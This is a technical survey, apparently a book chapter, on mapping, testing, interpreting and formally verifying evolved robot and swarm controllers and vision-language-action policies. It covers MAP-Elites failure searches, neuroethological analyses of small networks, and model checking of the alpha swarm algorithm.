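Some researchers mapped the behaviors available to a robot instead of the conditions that one controller could handle. In *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot*, Cully and Mouret (2013) observed that evolution normally discards useful controllers. While a six-legged robot is learning to walk straight ahead, many candidate controllers make it turn or walk backward. These score badly, even though a robot that can only walk straight has little use.

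Their algorithm, TBR-Evolution, keeps such gaits in an archive, sorted by where the robot ends up. It rewards a gait for being new, using

novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k,

where the d values are the distances from its endpoint to the k nearest endpoints of other gaits. If two gaits reach the same place, the archive keeps the one of higher quality. The algorithm also includes the transferability approach, so it favors gaits that the simulator probably models well. Cully and Mouret report that a few dozen short runs on the physical robot were enough to produce a repertoire of several hundred gaits that together could take it to every point within its reach.

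MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, sorts controllers into a grid by their behavior. The designer chooses a few measures of behavior and divides their ranges into cells. The algorithm runs a controller, finds the cell that matches its behavior, and stores it there if the cell is empty or holds a controller with a lower score. It then picks a stored controller at random, changes it slightly, and repeats the process. The filled grid shows the best controller found for each kind of behavior. Methods that search for solutions that are both good and varied are called quality-diversity algorithms.

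Cully, Clune and colleagues used such a map in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015) to help a six-legged robot cope with damage. They described each gait by the share of time each leg touched the ground, with five possible values per leg, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. They filled about 13,000 of them using a simulation of the undamaged robot. After an injury such as a broken leg, the physical robot tried promising gaits from different parts of the map and usually found one that worked in less than two minutes.

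A repertoire of this kind lists many controllers under one set of conditions, in this case an intact robot on a flat floor, whereas a behavioral envelope covers one controller under many conditions. The repertoire did not show which gaits would still work after the damage, so the damaged robot had to test them.

A map made in simulation can also include behaviors that are impossible on the robot. Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors*, searched for everything that eight robots could do together. Each robot could sense only whether another robot was in front of it. Its controller consisted of a forward speed and a turning speed for each of the two sensor readings, four numbers in all. An algorithm that rewarded novelty tried thousands of controllers in simulation and returned a small, varied selection.

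With a simulator adjusted to match measurements of the robots, the search found controllers that made groups gather, spread out or drive in a circle. On the physical robots, 27 of 30 controllers reproduced their simulated behavior within three attempts. Only 5 of 18 controllers from an unadjusted simulator did. The unadjusted simulator also produced two behaviors that never worked on the physical robots. In one, the simulated robots slid along the walls, which friction prevented the physical robots from doing.

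The count of 27 out of 30 shows that nearly all of these behaviors are possible, but not that they are reliable. A controller that works half of the time has an 87.5 percent chance of working at least once in three attempts. Finding its limits would still take many runs, on different floors, from different starting positions and with different numbers of robots.

### Searching for failures

The same algorithms can search for failures if the controller stays fixed and the search varies the conditions. Each cell of the map then holds the worst case found for one kind of situation. In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios in Shared Autonomy*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2021) applied MAP-Elites to a robot arm that a person steers. The robot tries to infer which object the person wants and helps them reach it. The search varied both the surroundings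 and the person's commands.

In simulation, MAP-Elites explored the possible scenarios more effectively than random sampling or a search for the single worst case. A worst-case search tends to return many versions of one failure. MAP-Elites looks for failures in different kinds of situations, which is more useful to an engineer who has to fix the causes. Theory had predicted some of the failures it found, but others were surprising.

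The share of failures in such a map is not a failure rate, because the trials were chosen to find weak spots. A cell without a failure may still be unsafe, since the search could have missed one there. For a VLA, the search could also vary the wording of the instruction, but someone would have to check that each new wording still describes the same task. Otherwise, the tester might count a sensible response to a different request as a failure.

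Each search needs many trials, so it usually has to run in a simulator. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to predict failures without one. Red teaming means deliberately looking for ways to make a system fail. The method uses an image generator to edit camera images from normal operation, for example by changing the lighting or adding distracting objects. A detector built for the particular policy then measures how unusual the edited images are for that policy and predicts how far the policy's success rate will fall.

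The team checked the predictions for learned policies in more than 500 physical trials under twelve altered conditions. The predicted and real success rates differed by less than 19 percentage points on average. The predictions are therefore too imprecise to determine whether a condition belongs to the envelope at p = 0.95, but they can separate a harmless change from a disastrous one. The team also collected new demonstrations under conditions that the method had predicted would be difficult, and further training on them raised success rates two to seven times. Image editing cannot reveal every weakness, since a slippery cup may look the same as a dry one.

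Perturbation benchmarks test different policies on the same fixed list of changes to familiar tasks. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) built *LIBERO-Plus* from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks on which many vision-language-action models (VLAs) score above 90 percent. They varied the object layout, camera position, robot's starting posture, instruction wording, lighting, background and image noise. In some cases, modest changes reduced success from 95 percent to below 30 percent. Policies were especially sensitive to camera position and starting posture.

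Changes to the wording did much less harm. Further tests suggested that this was because the policies tended to ignore the instruction altogether, so the result is not evidence that they understood different phrasings. In a familiar scene, the image alone is often enough to identify the task the policy was trained on there, so the policy can act correctly whatever the wording. Rewording the instruction cannot reveal this, because the correct action stays the same. The tester has to keep the scene and ask for a different object, so that a policy that ignores the instruction will pick up the wrong one.

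## Could anyone explain how an evolved controller worked?

A policy that ignores its instructions can pass many tests that reword them, because tests of behavior don't directly show what a controller relies on. From the early 1990s, some evolutionary roboticists tried to learn what their controllers relied on by looking inside the networks. They borrowed methods from neuroethology, the study of how nervous systems produce an animal's natural behavior. They changed the robot's surroundings, disabled parts of the network, and recorded the activity of its units, or artificial neurons, while the robot moved. Unlike biologists, they could read every unit exactly.

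### The robot that returned to its charger

Floreano and Mondada (1996), in *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, put a Khepera robot in a 40 by 45 cm arena. The room was dark except for a lamp tower in one corner, above a black patch of floor that served as a charger. A simulated battery lasted 50 actions, about 20 seconds, and refilled as soon as the robot reached the patch. The fitness function was V(1 − i), the formula from their corridor experiment without the factor for driving straight, so it rewarded only speed and keeping clear of the walls. The robot earned no fitness while on the patch, and its run ended when the battery was empty or after 150 actions.

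After 240 generations and ten days on the physical robot, the best controller drove quickly around the arena and returned to the charging patch with about a tenth of the battery's charge left. The scoring formula did not include the charger or the battery, but a robot that recharged had more time to earn points.

The network had twelve inputs, five hidden units and two motor outputs. Recurrent connections among the hidden units carried activity from one step to the next. Floreano and Mondada fitted the robot with a helmet that measured its position by laser, and recorded the activity of every unit while the robot drove. One hidden unit, h4, had low activity for most of each run. When the battery ran low, h4's activity rose until the robot reached the charger.

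They also started the robot from four points equally far from the charger. With a full battery it avoided the charger, and with a nearly empty one it drove straight there. The battery reading therefore changed the route, but this does not prove that h4 was responsible. Disabling h4 alone would have been a better test, but they do not report doing so.

They then held the recurrent signals constant, placed the robot at regularly spaced points and measured h4's activity once at each. Nearby points produced similar activity, so the measurements formed a kind of map. Floreano and Mondada conclude that the robot had developed an internal representation of its environment, and they compare h4 to the place cells in a rat's brain, which fire when the rat is in a particular place.

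The map is weak evidence for that conclusion. With the recurrent signals held constant, h4 depended only on the current sensor readings, and in a dark room with one lamp, brightness changes smoothly from place to place. Many units connected to the light sensors would produce a smooth map, and most of the other hidden units did. h4 had followed the battery level closely while the robot was driving, but the maps looked much the same with a full battery as with a low one, so h4's apparent role depended on how the researchers measured it.

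Moving the lamp gave a clearer result. In *Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers in Changing Environments*, Floreano put it in another corner and left the charger where it was. The robot drove to the new corner and searched there until its energy ran out. About 20 more generations of evolution produced a controller that coped with the new arrangement. This test required no recordings, and since the lamp was the only landmark, an engineer could have thought of it without examining the network.

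The recordings were more useful for explaining some of the robot's failures. From a few starting positions it missed the charger, usually by millimeters, but it could reach it from the same positions if it was already moving. The recurrent connections explain the difference, because they allow the same sensor readings to produce different movements depending on what happened just before. Testers mapping this robot's behavioral envelope would therefore have to include the network's activity in the starting conditions.

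### Tracing a network unit by unit

Cliff, Husbands and Harvey (1992), in *Analysis of Evolved Sensory-Motor Controllers*, analyzed two controllers for a simulated robot with two light sensors. The arena was circular, with black walls and a white floor and ceiling, and the robot scored by staying near the center. The two controllers came from separate populations and had 15 and 16 units.

The researchers simplified each wiring diagram by removing units that had no outgoing connections or stayed inactive during the behavior. They then switched off the simulated noise inside the network, which made it easier to see which units' activity rose and fell together.

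In one controller, a single unit worked as a switch. When bright visual input activated it, it suppressed another unit that would otherwise have made the robot spin. At the center, the sensors took in more of the dark wall, so the input dropped, the suppression ended, and the robot spun in place, which kept it there. The other controller used only the right-hand sensor and made the robot drive backward and circle tightly at the center. Covering the left sensor should not affect this second controller but could well disrupt the first, so controllers with similar test results can have different weaknesses.

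Both controllers depended on the ratio of the wall's height to the floor's width, because that ratio determined how bright the center looked. The ratio had stayed the same throughout evolution. Cliff and colleagues were already working on varying the arena's dimensions between trials so that controllers would work in any circular arena.

The same group found a less obvious dependence in a robot with only touch sensors. *Analysing Recurrent Dynamical Networks Evolved for Robot Control* (Husbands, Harvey and Cliff, 1993) describes a unit whose output drifted at random between 0.55 and 0.79. One motor switched from half speed to full speed at 0.67, so the noise made the robot alternate between circling and driving straight. The resulting wide path kept it away from the walls more of the time. On less noisy hardware the alternation might stop, and a tester could not foresee this from the controller's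 score.

Husbands, Harvey and colleagues (1997) briefly explain in *Artificial Evolution* how the Sussex gantry robot approached a triangle and avoided a rectangle. The robot turned until two patches of the camera image differed in brightness, then drove straight. The patches were placed so that the robot locked on to the triangle's sloping edge. If this explanation is right, another shape with a similar edge might have attracted the robot too.

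*Robot Space Exploration by Trial and Error* (Jakobi, Husbands and Smith, 1998) compared more than 50 successful controllers for this kind of task, built from four types of network. All of them used one or both of two related strategies. The first compared two points in the image that differed in brightness only when the robot faced the triangle. The second used two points, one above the other. As the robot turned toward a triangle, the lower point brightened clearly before the upper one, which did not happen with a rectangle. A tester who knew these strategies could prepare misleading shapes for the next controller before seeing its network.

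### Attractors and untested starting points

While tracing a network explains particular runs, dynamical analysis is an attempt to describe every run at once. It uses the system's state, the list of values that determines what happens next. An attractor is a state, or a repeating cycle of states, that the system approaches from all nearby states. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting states that lead to it. A phase portrait is a diagram of the possible states, with arrows showing where the system goes from each one.

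A single unit from the Sussex networks makes a small example. The unit adds up its inputs, halves the sum and keeps the result between 0 and 1. If it has three connections back to itself and no other input, then, ignoring noise,

next output = 1.5 × current output, up to a maximum of 1.

From 0.1, the output goes to 0.15, 0.23, 0.34, 0.51, 0.76 and then 1, where it stays. The phase portrait is a line from 0 to 1 on which every arrow points toward 1. The attractor is 1, and its basin contains every value above 0, so the outcome from a starting value such as 0.37 is known without testing it. At exactly 0 the output would not change, but a little positive noise would start it rising. The unit therefore switches itself on and stays on until another unit suppresses it. With only one connection back to itself, the multiplier would be 0.5 and the output would fall toward 0 instead.

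Applying this to a robot means including its body and surroundings in the state. Cliff, Harvey and Husbands therefore treat the controller and its environment as two coupled dynamical systems in *General visual robot controller networks via artificial evolution*. Husbands, Harvey and Cliff study the attractors of evolved sighted robots in *Circle in the round*.

Such a portrait could predict the center-seeking robot's behavior. In an empty circular arena, the robot's sensor readings depend only on its distance from the center and its heading relative to the center. If the network's activity settles quickly, those two numbers nearly determine the next movement. An analyst could place the simulated robot at each combination of 20 distances and 36 headings, record one short movement from each, and draw the movements as 720 arrows. The analyst could then follow the arrows from any point, including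 points between the tested ones, to predict where the robot would end up. If some arrows led into an endless loop along the wall, the portrait would show which starting positions were affected, including ones that a few dozen random trials might miss.

The method is much harder to apply when the network has memory. Five hidden units, each divided into ten activity levels, have 100,000 possible internal states for every position and heading. Noise can also push a robot from one basin of attraction into another, and a portrait made in simulation contains the simulator's errors.

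In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception*, Beer (2003) analyzed a simulated agent that had evolved to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. Its network had 14 units. The agent moved from side to side under an object before catching or avoiding it, so its own movements helped produce the sensor readings that distinguished the two shapes. Beer used the agent to study what a dynamical explanation involves, not as a serious model of how animals categorize objects.

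Wischmann and Pasemann (2006) studied a more practical case in *The Emergence of Communication by Evolving Dynamical Systems*. They evolved small networks for groups of ten simulated robots, which searched for food, represented by a black patch on a white floor, and called one another to it. They then drew a bifurcation diagram, which shows how a network's attractor changes as one sensor reading changes. The output that triggered the call stayed constant on the white floor, where the floor sensor read −1, but repeated a four-step cycle on the black patch, where the sensor read between 0.8 and 1. The robot called once per cycle.

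According to the diagram, calling began at a reading of about −0.7. A light gray floor should therefore set off false calls, at least when no obstacle or other robot is nearby. Tests that used only white floors and black patches could not reveal this fault.

The analysis also explained why this controller did worse than another one in larger groups. The robots could hear separate signals but not a continuous tone. If four robots at the food each called every four steps, but at different moments, their calls could fill every step with sound. Robots still searching would then hear nothing. The other controller called at irregular intervals, which made a continuous tone less likely.

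### Disabling parts of the network

Recording a unit's activity can fail to reveal its role. Di Paolo evolved a light-seeking robot whose units kept the same average activity whatever the sensors detected, so their activity could not directly correspond to what the robot sensed. Disabling a unit, which neuroscientists call lesioning, tests whether the behavior depends on it.

Lesions are easy to misread too. When Floreano and Mondada cut all the recurrent connections in the homing robot, it could no longer even navigate properly. The connections were necessary, but the result doesn't show what each one did. Disabling units one at a time is more precise, but it misses a unit's role when another unit can take over.

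Suppose a robot scores 100 if unit C and at least one of units A and B are working, and 0 otherwise. Disabling either A or B alone doesn't change the score, but disabling both reduces it to 0. An analyst who disabled only one unit at a time would wrongly conclude that the score depends only on C.

Alon Keinan, Eytan Ruppin and colleagues developed a method in 2004 that shares out the credit using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. The analyst imagines starting with every unit disabled and restoring them one by one in some order. A unit's credit is the average improvement when it is restored, over all possible orders:

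creditᵢ = average of [v(Bᵢ with i) − v(Bᵢ)],

where Bᵢ is the set of units restored before unit i and v is the robot's score when only the listed units work. Three units can be restored in six orders. In the example, restoring C raises the score in four of them, restoring A does so in one and restoring B in one. C therefore gets about 67 points, and A and B get about 17 each.

An exact calculation needs the score for every combination of working units. Ten units have 1,024 combinations, and 30 have more than a billion. In *Axiomatic Scalable Neurocontroller Analysis via the Shapley Value* (2006), Keinan and colleagues presented versions of the calculation that need only a sample of these combinations, and used them on simulated food-seeking agents with up to 100 neural elements. Sampling 1,000 orders for 100 units can still take 100,000 runs. At 24 seconds per run, a physical robot would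 need about four weeks.

A unit's credit also depends on the trials. If a unit matters only when the robot gets stuck in a corner, and no trial includes a corner, its credit is zero. Removing it would leave the score unchanged but make the robot less safe.

### Did an explanation change anyone's decision?

The researchers usually analyzed controllers that had already done well, so their analyses explained success after the fact. Floreano and Mondada chose the best individual of the last generation, and Cliff and colleagues chose the best from their two highest-scoring populations. To test whether an analysis can identify an unreliable controller, someone would have to predict which networks in a mix of good and bad ones would fail, without knowing their test results, and then run the robots.

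Wischmann and Pasemann came closer to using an analysis in design. After explaining the problem with simultaneous calls, they continued evolving the controller in groups of 25 robots. The new controller called about half as often and briefly interrupted its own calls when it heard another robot. But the weakness had also been visible from counting how often robots found food in groups of different sizes. The analysis explained the cause and gave a reason to expect that evolving the controller in larger groups would help.

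Jakobi and colleagues thought evolutionary robotics needed such studies to develop into an engineering method, and warned that "without them the field will die". The studies were difficult because the work grew quickly with the size of the network. Hülse, Wischmann and colleagues say in *Dynamical Systems in the Sensorimotor Loop* that small networks make a thorough investigation practical. Most of the networks in these cases had between 12 and 20 units, including inputs and outputs.

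### Looking inside a VLA

A network with billions of weights is too large for anyone to trace by redrawing its wiring diagram, so researchers who study VLAs look for patterns of activity linked to something they can name, such as an object's position or the arm's speed.

One common tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a fact from the network's internal activity. Lu, Li and colleagues trained probes on OpenVLA in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States and Integration into a Cognitive Architecture* (2025). In simulated tasks, probes on most layers were more than 90 percent accurate at identifying how objects were arranged and what the robot was doing. This is the same kind of evidence as the recordings of h4, with many more measurements. It shows that the network contains the information, but not that the policy uses it to choose its movements.

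Changing the activity tests that. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Häon, Stocking and colleagues worked with the feedforward layers of the network, each of which produces a sum

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ.

The vectors v are fixed after training, while the strengths a depend on the current input. Comparing a vector with the model's vocabulary shows which words it is most closely related to, such as "fast" or "up". The researchers grouped vectors with related words and set their strengths to a chosen value while the policy ran. This changed how the robot moved, in simulation and on a physical UR5 arm, without further training.

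This experiment is stronger evidence that internal activity affects behavior than the recordings from the homing robot, because the researchers changed the activity and observed the result on hardware. It is much weaker as an explanation of the whole controller. Cliff and colleagues could follow a signal from the light sensors to the wheels through every unit involved, but finding a group of vectors that changes the arm's speed leaves most of the VLA unexplained, including why it might miss a cup.

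A controller's internal activity can also help predict failure without a full explanation of how it works. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained a small detector on the internal features of vision-language-action models (VLAs) during successful and failed runs. At each moment, the detector scores how likely the current run is to fail. They set the alarm threshold using runs with known outcomes, so that only a chosen share of successful runs should cause a false alarm. They tested the detector with several VLAs, in simulation and on physical robots, including on tasks it had not been trained on. It generally balanced accuracy and early warning better than the methods they compared it with.

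None of the older analyses made predictions of this kind during a run. The limit on false alarms holds only if new runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold, which is uncertain on an unfamiliar task. The detector also doesn't identify the cause of a failure, so an engineer still has to find out whether it was the lighting, the grasp or the instruction. And the detector might not raise an alarm if a policy smoothly picks up the wrong bottle, because the policy's internal activity may look much like that of a successful run.

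## Could emergent behavior be proved correct?

Recordings of a controller's internal activity explain only the runs that someone recorded. A proof would cover every run that a model of the robot and its surroundings allows, including runs nobody thought to try. Brooks had listed such proofs among the challenges for behavior-based robotics. Several groups attempted them, first for single robots and later for swarms.

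### Controllers designed for proof

At SRI International, Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling designed controllers from the start with the aim of proving them correct. They treated the robot and the world as two interacting automata, machines that move from one state to another depending on their inputs. They called the approach situated automata and used it to program Flakey, the robot that drove around SRI's ordinary offices.

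*The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1986) defines what a controller knows by how its state corresponds to the state of the world, so the robot does not have to store any sentences about the world. *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents* (Kaelbling and Rosenschein, 1990) puts the definition this way: a variable x in the controller carries the information p if p is true in every possible state of the world in which x has its present value.

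Suppose one bit of a controller turns on when an infrared sensor receives a strong signal. If there is a wall within 8 cm in every possible state where the bit is on, the bit carries the information that a wall is near. If sunlight can also turn it on, the bit carries only the information that either a wall is near or sunlight is hitting the sensor. A designer can follow such facts through a circuit, gate by gate, and prove what each signal means. But the proof depends on which states of the world the designer considers possible, so a designer who forgets about sunlight can prove that a wall is near when there is none.

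Kaelbling and Rosenschein also wrote Gapps, a programming language for choosing actions. The programmer states a goal and gives rules for reducing it to simpler goals, and a compiler turns these into a circuit that pairs conditions with actions. The program is correct if, whenever a condition is true, its action "leads to" the goal. If the goal is to keep something true, the action must ensure it is still true at the next moment. If the goal is to achieve something new, the action only has to be compatible with achieving it eventually.

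The second requirement is very weak. A robot that sits still forever never makes it impossible to reach its charger, so sitting still could count as leading to the charger. Kaelbling and Rosenschein acknowledge this and say that progress toward a goal is hard to define without referring to a particular task. A designer can add a stricter definition for each task, but then has to model how the robot's actions change the world.

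### Predicting whether a mission will succeed

Lyons, Arkin and colleagues (2017), in *Performance Verification for Robot Missions in Uncertain Environments*, built their method around a model of the environment. They wanted to know how likely a robot was to succeed at a dangerous mission before sending it. They pointed out that much robot verification leaves out the environment, so it might prove that a bomb-disposal robot has cut the power wire but not that the bomb has failed to explode.

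An operator assembles the mission from a library of behaviors. One behavior drives the robot by adding a velocity toward the next waypoint, a velocity away from obstacles and a small random velocity. The verification software combines the mission program with models of the robot, its sensors and the building. From these it derives a function that calculates the value of every variable after one control cycle from the values before it. The software applies this function repeatedly to probability distributions to predict where the robot might be at each moment, without having to list all the possible states.

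The operator specifies success as

distance from goal ≤ R and mission time ≤ T.

Suppose each control cycle adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 cm along the robot's path. After 100 cycles, the total error has a standard deviation of √100 × 1 cm = 10 cm. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the robot stops within 10 cm of its goal about 68 percent of the time and within 20 cm about 95 percent of the time.

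Obstacles make this harder, because the robot turns aside only if it comes close to one. The software has to apply the avoidance movement only to the possible positions near the obstacle. Lyons and colleagues therefore tag each group of positions with a color and give the same color to the sensor readings from those positions. The number of groups grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the software keeps only the ten most probable.

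The team's earlier predictions for single robots were close to the results. On a route with five waypoints, the software predicted a 72 percent success rate, and the robot succeeded in 28 of 40 runs, or 70 percent. Forty runs is a fairly weak test, since the 95 percent interval is about 55 to 82 percent. When a robot had one minute to find an object in a room, the software predicted 85 percent, and the robot succeeded in 88 of 106 runs, or 83 percent. The software also correctly identified the third waypoint as the most likely to cause trouble. The robot often got stuck at a corner there, a cause the software did not represent because its model contained no walls.

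In 2017, the team tested two robots that took turns advancing through a laboratory with one to three trash cans in uncertain positions. When the software predicted certain success, the robots met the requirement in at least 99 of 100 runs. Predictions between 0 and 100 percent were less reliable. In another mission, the software predicted an 18 percent chance that a robot would meet a 415-second time limit, but the robot succeeded in 76 percent of 50 runs.

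A small timing error could explain such a large miss. If the robot's finishing times had a standard deviation of 5 seconds, predicting an average just 8 seconds too long would lower the predicted chance of finishing in time from 76 percent to 18 percent. Lyons and colleagues advise operators to avoid requirements in this uncertain range, for instance by setting a longer time limit or choosing a different robot. The method is therefore better at showing that a mission has a comfortable margin than at giving its exact chance of success.

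### Writing down what a swarm should do

For a swarm, even stating the desired behavior precisely takes some work. *On Formal Specification of Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems* (Winfield, Sa and colleagues, 2005) does this for the alpha algorithm, which keeps a group of robots together by radio. Each robot drives forward and counts the others within radio range, but it can't tell where they are. If the count falls below a threshold, α, the robot turns around. When it has enough neighbors again, it turns in a random direction so that the swarm doesn't clump together.

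Winfield and colleagues wrote the rules and the desired result in temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. The symbol □ means "at every moment from now on" and ◇ means "at some moment, now or later". One property they wanted was that every robot should keep regaining contact with the others. For robot i, this is

□◇ connectedᵢ,

or "at every moment, robot i is connected then or will be later". The robot may lose contact many times, but never for good. Reversing the symbols gives a stricter property. ◇□ connectedᵢ means that from some moment on, the robot never loses contact again.

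To make the rules manageable, the team put the robots on a grid with four directions of movement, set α to 1 and left out collision avoidance. They specified the swarm but did not yet prove that it had the property.

### Checking every possible run

Dixon, Winfield and colleagues (2012), in *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, tried to prove emergent behavior correct by model checking. A model checker is a program that searches all the states a simplified model of the system can reach and tests whether a property holds on every possible run. If the property fails, the program prints a run that violates it, called a counterexample.

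Dixon and colleagues put two or three robots on a grid whose edges wrap around, so a robot that leaves at the top reappears at the bottom. If the robots took turns, or moved at varying speeds, the property failed in every case. Some of these failures were unrealistic, because one robot could take hundreds of steps before another took any. They concluded that moving all the robots at once matched the physical swarm better.

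With simultaneous moves, the property held for two robots and failed for three. In one counterexample, two neighboring robots drive north and stay connected. The third starts beside them but drives south, loses contact after one step and turns around. By the time it returns to its starting square, the nearer of the other two is two squares ahead, just out of range. All three then drive north at the same speed, so the third never catches up.

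Neither increasing the radio range to two squares nor raising α to 2 solved the problem. The team also saw a robot trail behind the other two in a simulation without a fixed grid size, so the small grid was not the cause. Dixon's *Verifying Properties of Robot Swarms* (2015) connects these counterexamples to a flaw in the algorithm. If only a single link joins part of the swarm to the rest, losing that link can split the swarm permanently. Model checking confirmed this flaw, which earlier work with the algorithm had already documented.

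### How the number of states grows

Three robots are a very small swarm, but adding more soon makes the search impractical. Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2015), in *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours*, give the approximate number of states as

(d × m² × v)^r,

where d is the number of directions, m is the number of squares along each side of the grid, v is the number of combinations of a robot's other variables, and r is the number of robots. With four directions and two modes of movement, the formula gives these upper limits:

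| Robots | 5 × 5 grid | 8 × 8 grid | 16 × 16 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 512 | 2,048 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 262,144 | 4.2 million |
| 3 | 8 million | 134 million | 8.6 billion |
| 10 | about 10²³ | about 10²⁷ | about 10³³ |

A finer grid increases the number of states, but extra robots increase it much faster. Researchers call this state explosion.

Antuña and colleagues reduced the number of states by describing every robot's position relative to one reference robot. Identical formations then count as one state, wherever they are on the grid and whichever way they face. This divides the number of states by d × m², which is 256 on an 8 × 8 grid. For three robots on a 6 × 6 grid, the time for one check fell from almost ten hours to seven minutes. But the reduction is the same factor for ten robots as for three, so checking still becomes impractical as robots are added.

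Savas Konur, Dixon and Michael Fisher avoided much of the state explosion by ignoring positions. They studied robots that search for food, grab it, carry it home, deposit it and rest, and counted only how many robots were doing each activity. Tracking each of 100 robots separately would give 5¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁷⁰, possible combinations of activities, while counting them gives 4,598,126, before adding timers. The team used a probabilistic model checker, which calculates how likely a property is to hold, to study questions such as whether the swarm would gain enough energy within a given time. A model without positions cannot show robots blocking each other's way to the nest unless its designers include that effect in the probabilities.

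In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015) checked a smaller abstract model whose results apply to a swarm of any size, and tried the method on the alpha algorithm. A theorem prover derives the property from logical formulas instead of searching through states. Behdenna, Dixon and Fisher, in *Deductive verification of simple foraging robotic behaviours*, used one for foraging robots, adding more robots, more food and time limits in stages. According to Kegeleirs and Birattari (2025), in *Towards applied swarm robotics*, formal verification of swarms remains a major challenge because newer methods may need extensive expert knowledge, cover only the software or run into the same problems of scale.

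### A broken robot can be worse than a dead one

In these models of the alpha algorithm, every robot follows its rules. In *Safety in Numbers* (2006), Winfield and Julien Nembrini examined what happens if a robot breaks down. They used failure mode and effects analysis, a standard engineering method for listing the ways each part can fail and working out the consequences. Their swarm used a related algorithm to stay together while moving toward a beacon.

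A robot that failed completely did little harm. It stopped sending messages, so the others no longer counted it as a neighbor and drove around it like any other obstacle. A robot whose motors failed while its radio kept working was worse. The others still counted it as a neighbor and tried to stay near it, so it could hold the swarm in place.

This result undermines the common assumption that a swarm tolerates faults simply because it has many robots. It also shows why the choice of model matters. A model checker could find the anchoring problem if the model allowed each robot to be working, stuck or dead, but the modeller would first have to think of a robot that is stuck while its radio still works. Adding these conditions would also multiply the number of states by up to 3^r for r robots, or 27 for three.

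### What a proof leaves out

A proof about a robot applies only to a model of it, so there is still a reality gap between the model and the world. Dixon and colleagues decided how their simulated robots should take turns by comparing the results with those from physical robots. Antuña and colleagues rejected simultaneous moves because such moves let two robots swap squares, which is physically impossible. They also built a new model that they considered closer to the original algorithm, and it gave different results for some of the same properties. Both models can be free of logical errors, but a user still has to decide which one describes the robots.

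The usual reply is that an imperfect model can still expose design errors with little effort. A desktop computer found the three-robot counterexample on a 5 × 5 grid in less than an hour. Anyone can follow it step by step and check whether physical robots could do the same, which is easier than judging whether a model is accurate in general. The counterexample also applies to larger grids, because it does not depend on the grid's edges. A successful proof is harder to extend, as the change from two robots to three shows. Dixon does not expect verification to replace experiments or simulations.

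Lyons and colleagues give another example of a result that took little effort. Their software predicted that one mission would always end in a collision if the robot estimated its position only from the movement of its wheels. In the model, moving the final waypoints by 15 cm solved the problem. They did not repeat this comparison on the robot, but a designer would want to know that success depended on such a small change.

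### Proofs about neural networks

Researchers have developed similar methods for small neural controllers. In closed-loop verification, a program starts with a set of possible situations, calculates every command the network could give, and works out every situation that could follow. It repeats this for a fixed number of steps and checks that none of the resulting sets contains a collision.

The calculation usually has to approximate, and the errors can add up. Suppose a robot is x meters from a wall, and one neural unit sets how far it moves toward the wall in the next second:

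u = max(0, 0.5x − 1).

Suppose a robot starts 4 to 6 meters from an obstacle and moves 1 to 2 meters closer, moving farther when it starts farther away. Its new distance is between 3 and 4 meters. A crude method that combines the extremes gives a wider range, from 4 − 2 = 2 to 6 − 1 = 5 meters. After two more steps, the crude range is −1 to 5 meters, which includes a collision, even though the robot never gets closer than 2 meters. Better methods track how position and movement depend on each other, but this takes more computation. In a network where each unit can be either on or off, 100 units have about 10³⁰ combinations.

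One long-standing problem in ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, involves a car whose cruise control is a neural network with five hidden layers of 20 units each. The tools must show that the car keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead brakes. The network receives speeds and distances as numbers, and equations describe how both cars move.

VLAs are far larger, and they receive images. Faster computers and better proof methods may help with the size, but the images create a different problem. A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and nobody has an exact rule for which combinations of those numbers show a cup on a table. Without that rule, an engineer cannot state the property "the robot picks up the cup" in terms of the network's inputs.

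One solution is to assume a maximum perception error, for example that the robot always locates the cup to within 2 cm, and prove that the rest of the controller works under that assumption. Tests then have to support that maximum, because a low average error doesn't rule out larger ones. If the error is within the limit for 99 percent of images and errors are independent, it stays within the limit throughout a run of 100 images only about 37 percent of the time. Safety filters avoid the need to analyze the VLA's network, but they depend on a similar assumption about perception.

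### Combining proof with other evidence

*AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proposes a process for deciding whether a swarm's emergent behavior is safe enough, using a swarm that runs a public cloakroom as an example. The process is adapted from AMLAS, a method for building a safety case (an organized argument backed by evidence) for machine learning. Its six stages run from defining the scope and the safety requirements to verifying the model and deploying it. Developers can use proofs, simulations and physical trials as evidence, but must explain how each supports a particular safety requirement.

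*Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) applies this process and combines model checking with simulations and physical robots. It criticizes earlier formal models for not using simulation data to set their values. Such data makes the model more realistic, but if robots get stuck more or less often in simulation than in reality, the model checker will use the wrong figure.

AERoS also asks developers to state safety requirements for the swarm as a whole, not just for each robot. Dixon and colleagues, for example, checked a property that four robots could satisfy even after splitting into two pairs that never meet again, because each robot would still count as connected.

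## Which of these controllers left the laboratory, and after what tests?

Most behavior-based and evolved controllers never left the laboratory, so they didn't need a safety case. The best-known exceptions controlled a rover on Mars, a robot dog, a vacuum cleaner and a small fleet of boats.

### From Rocky III to Rocky 3.2

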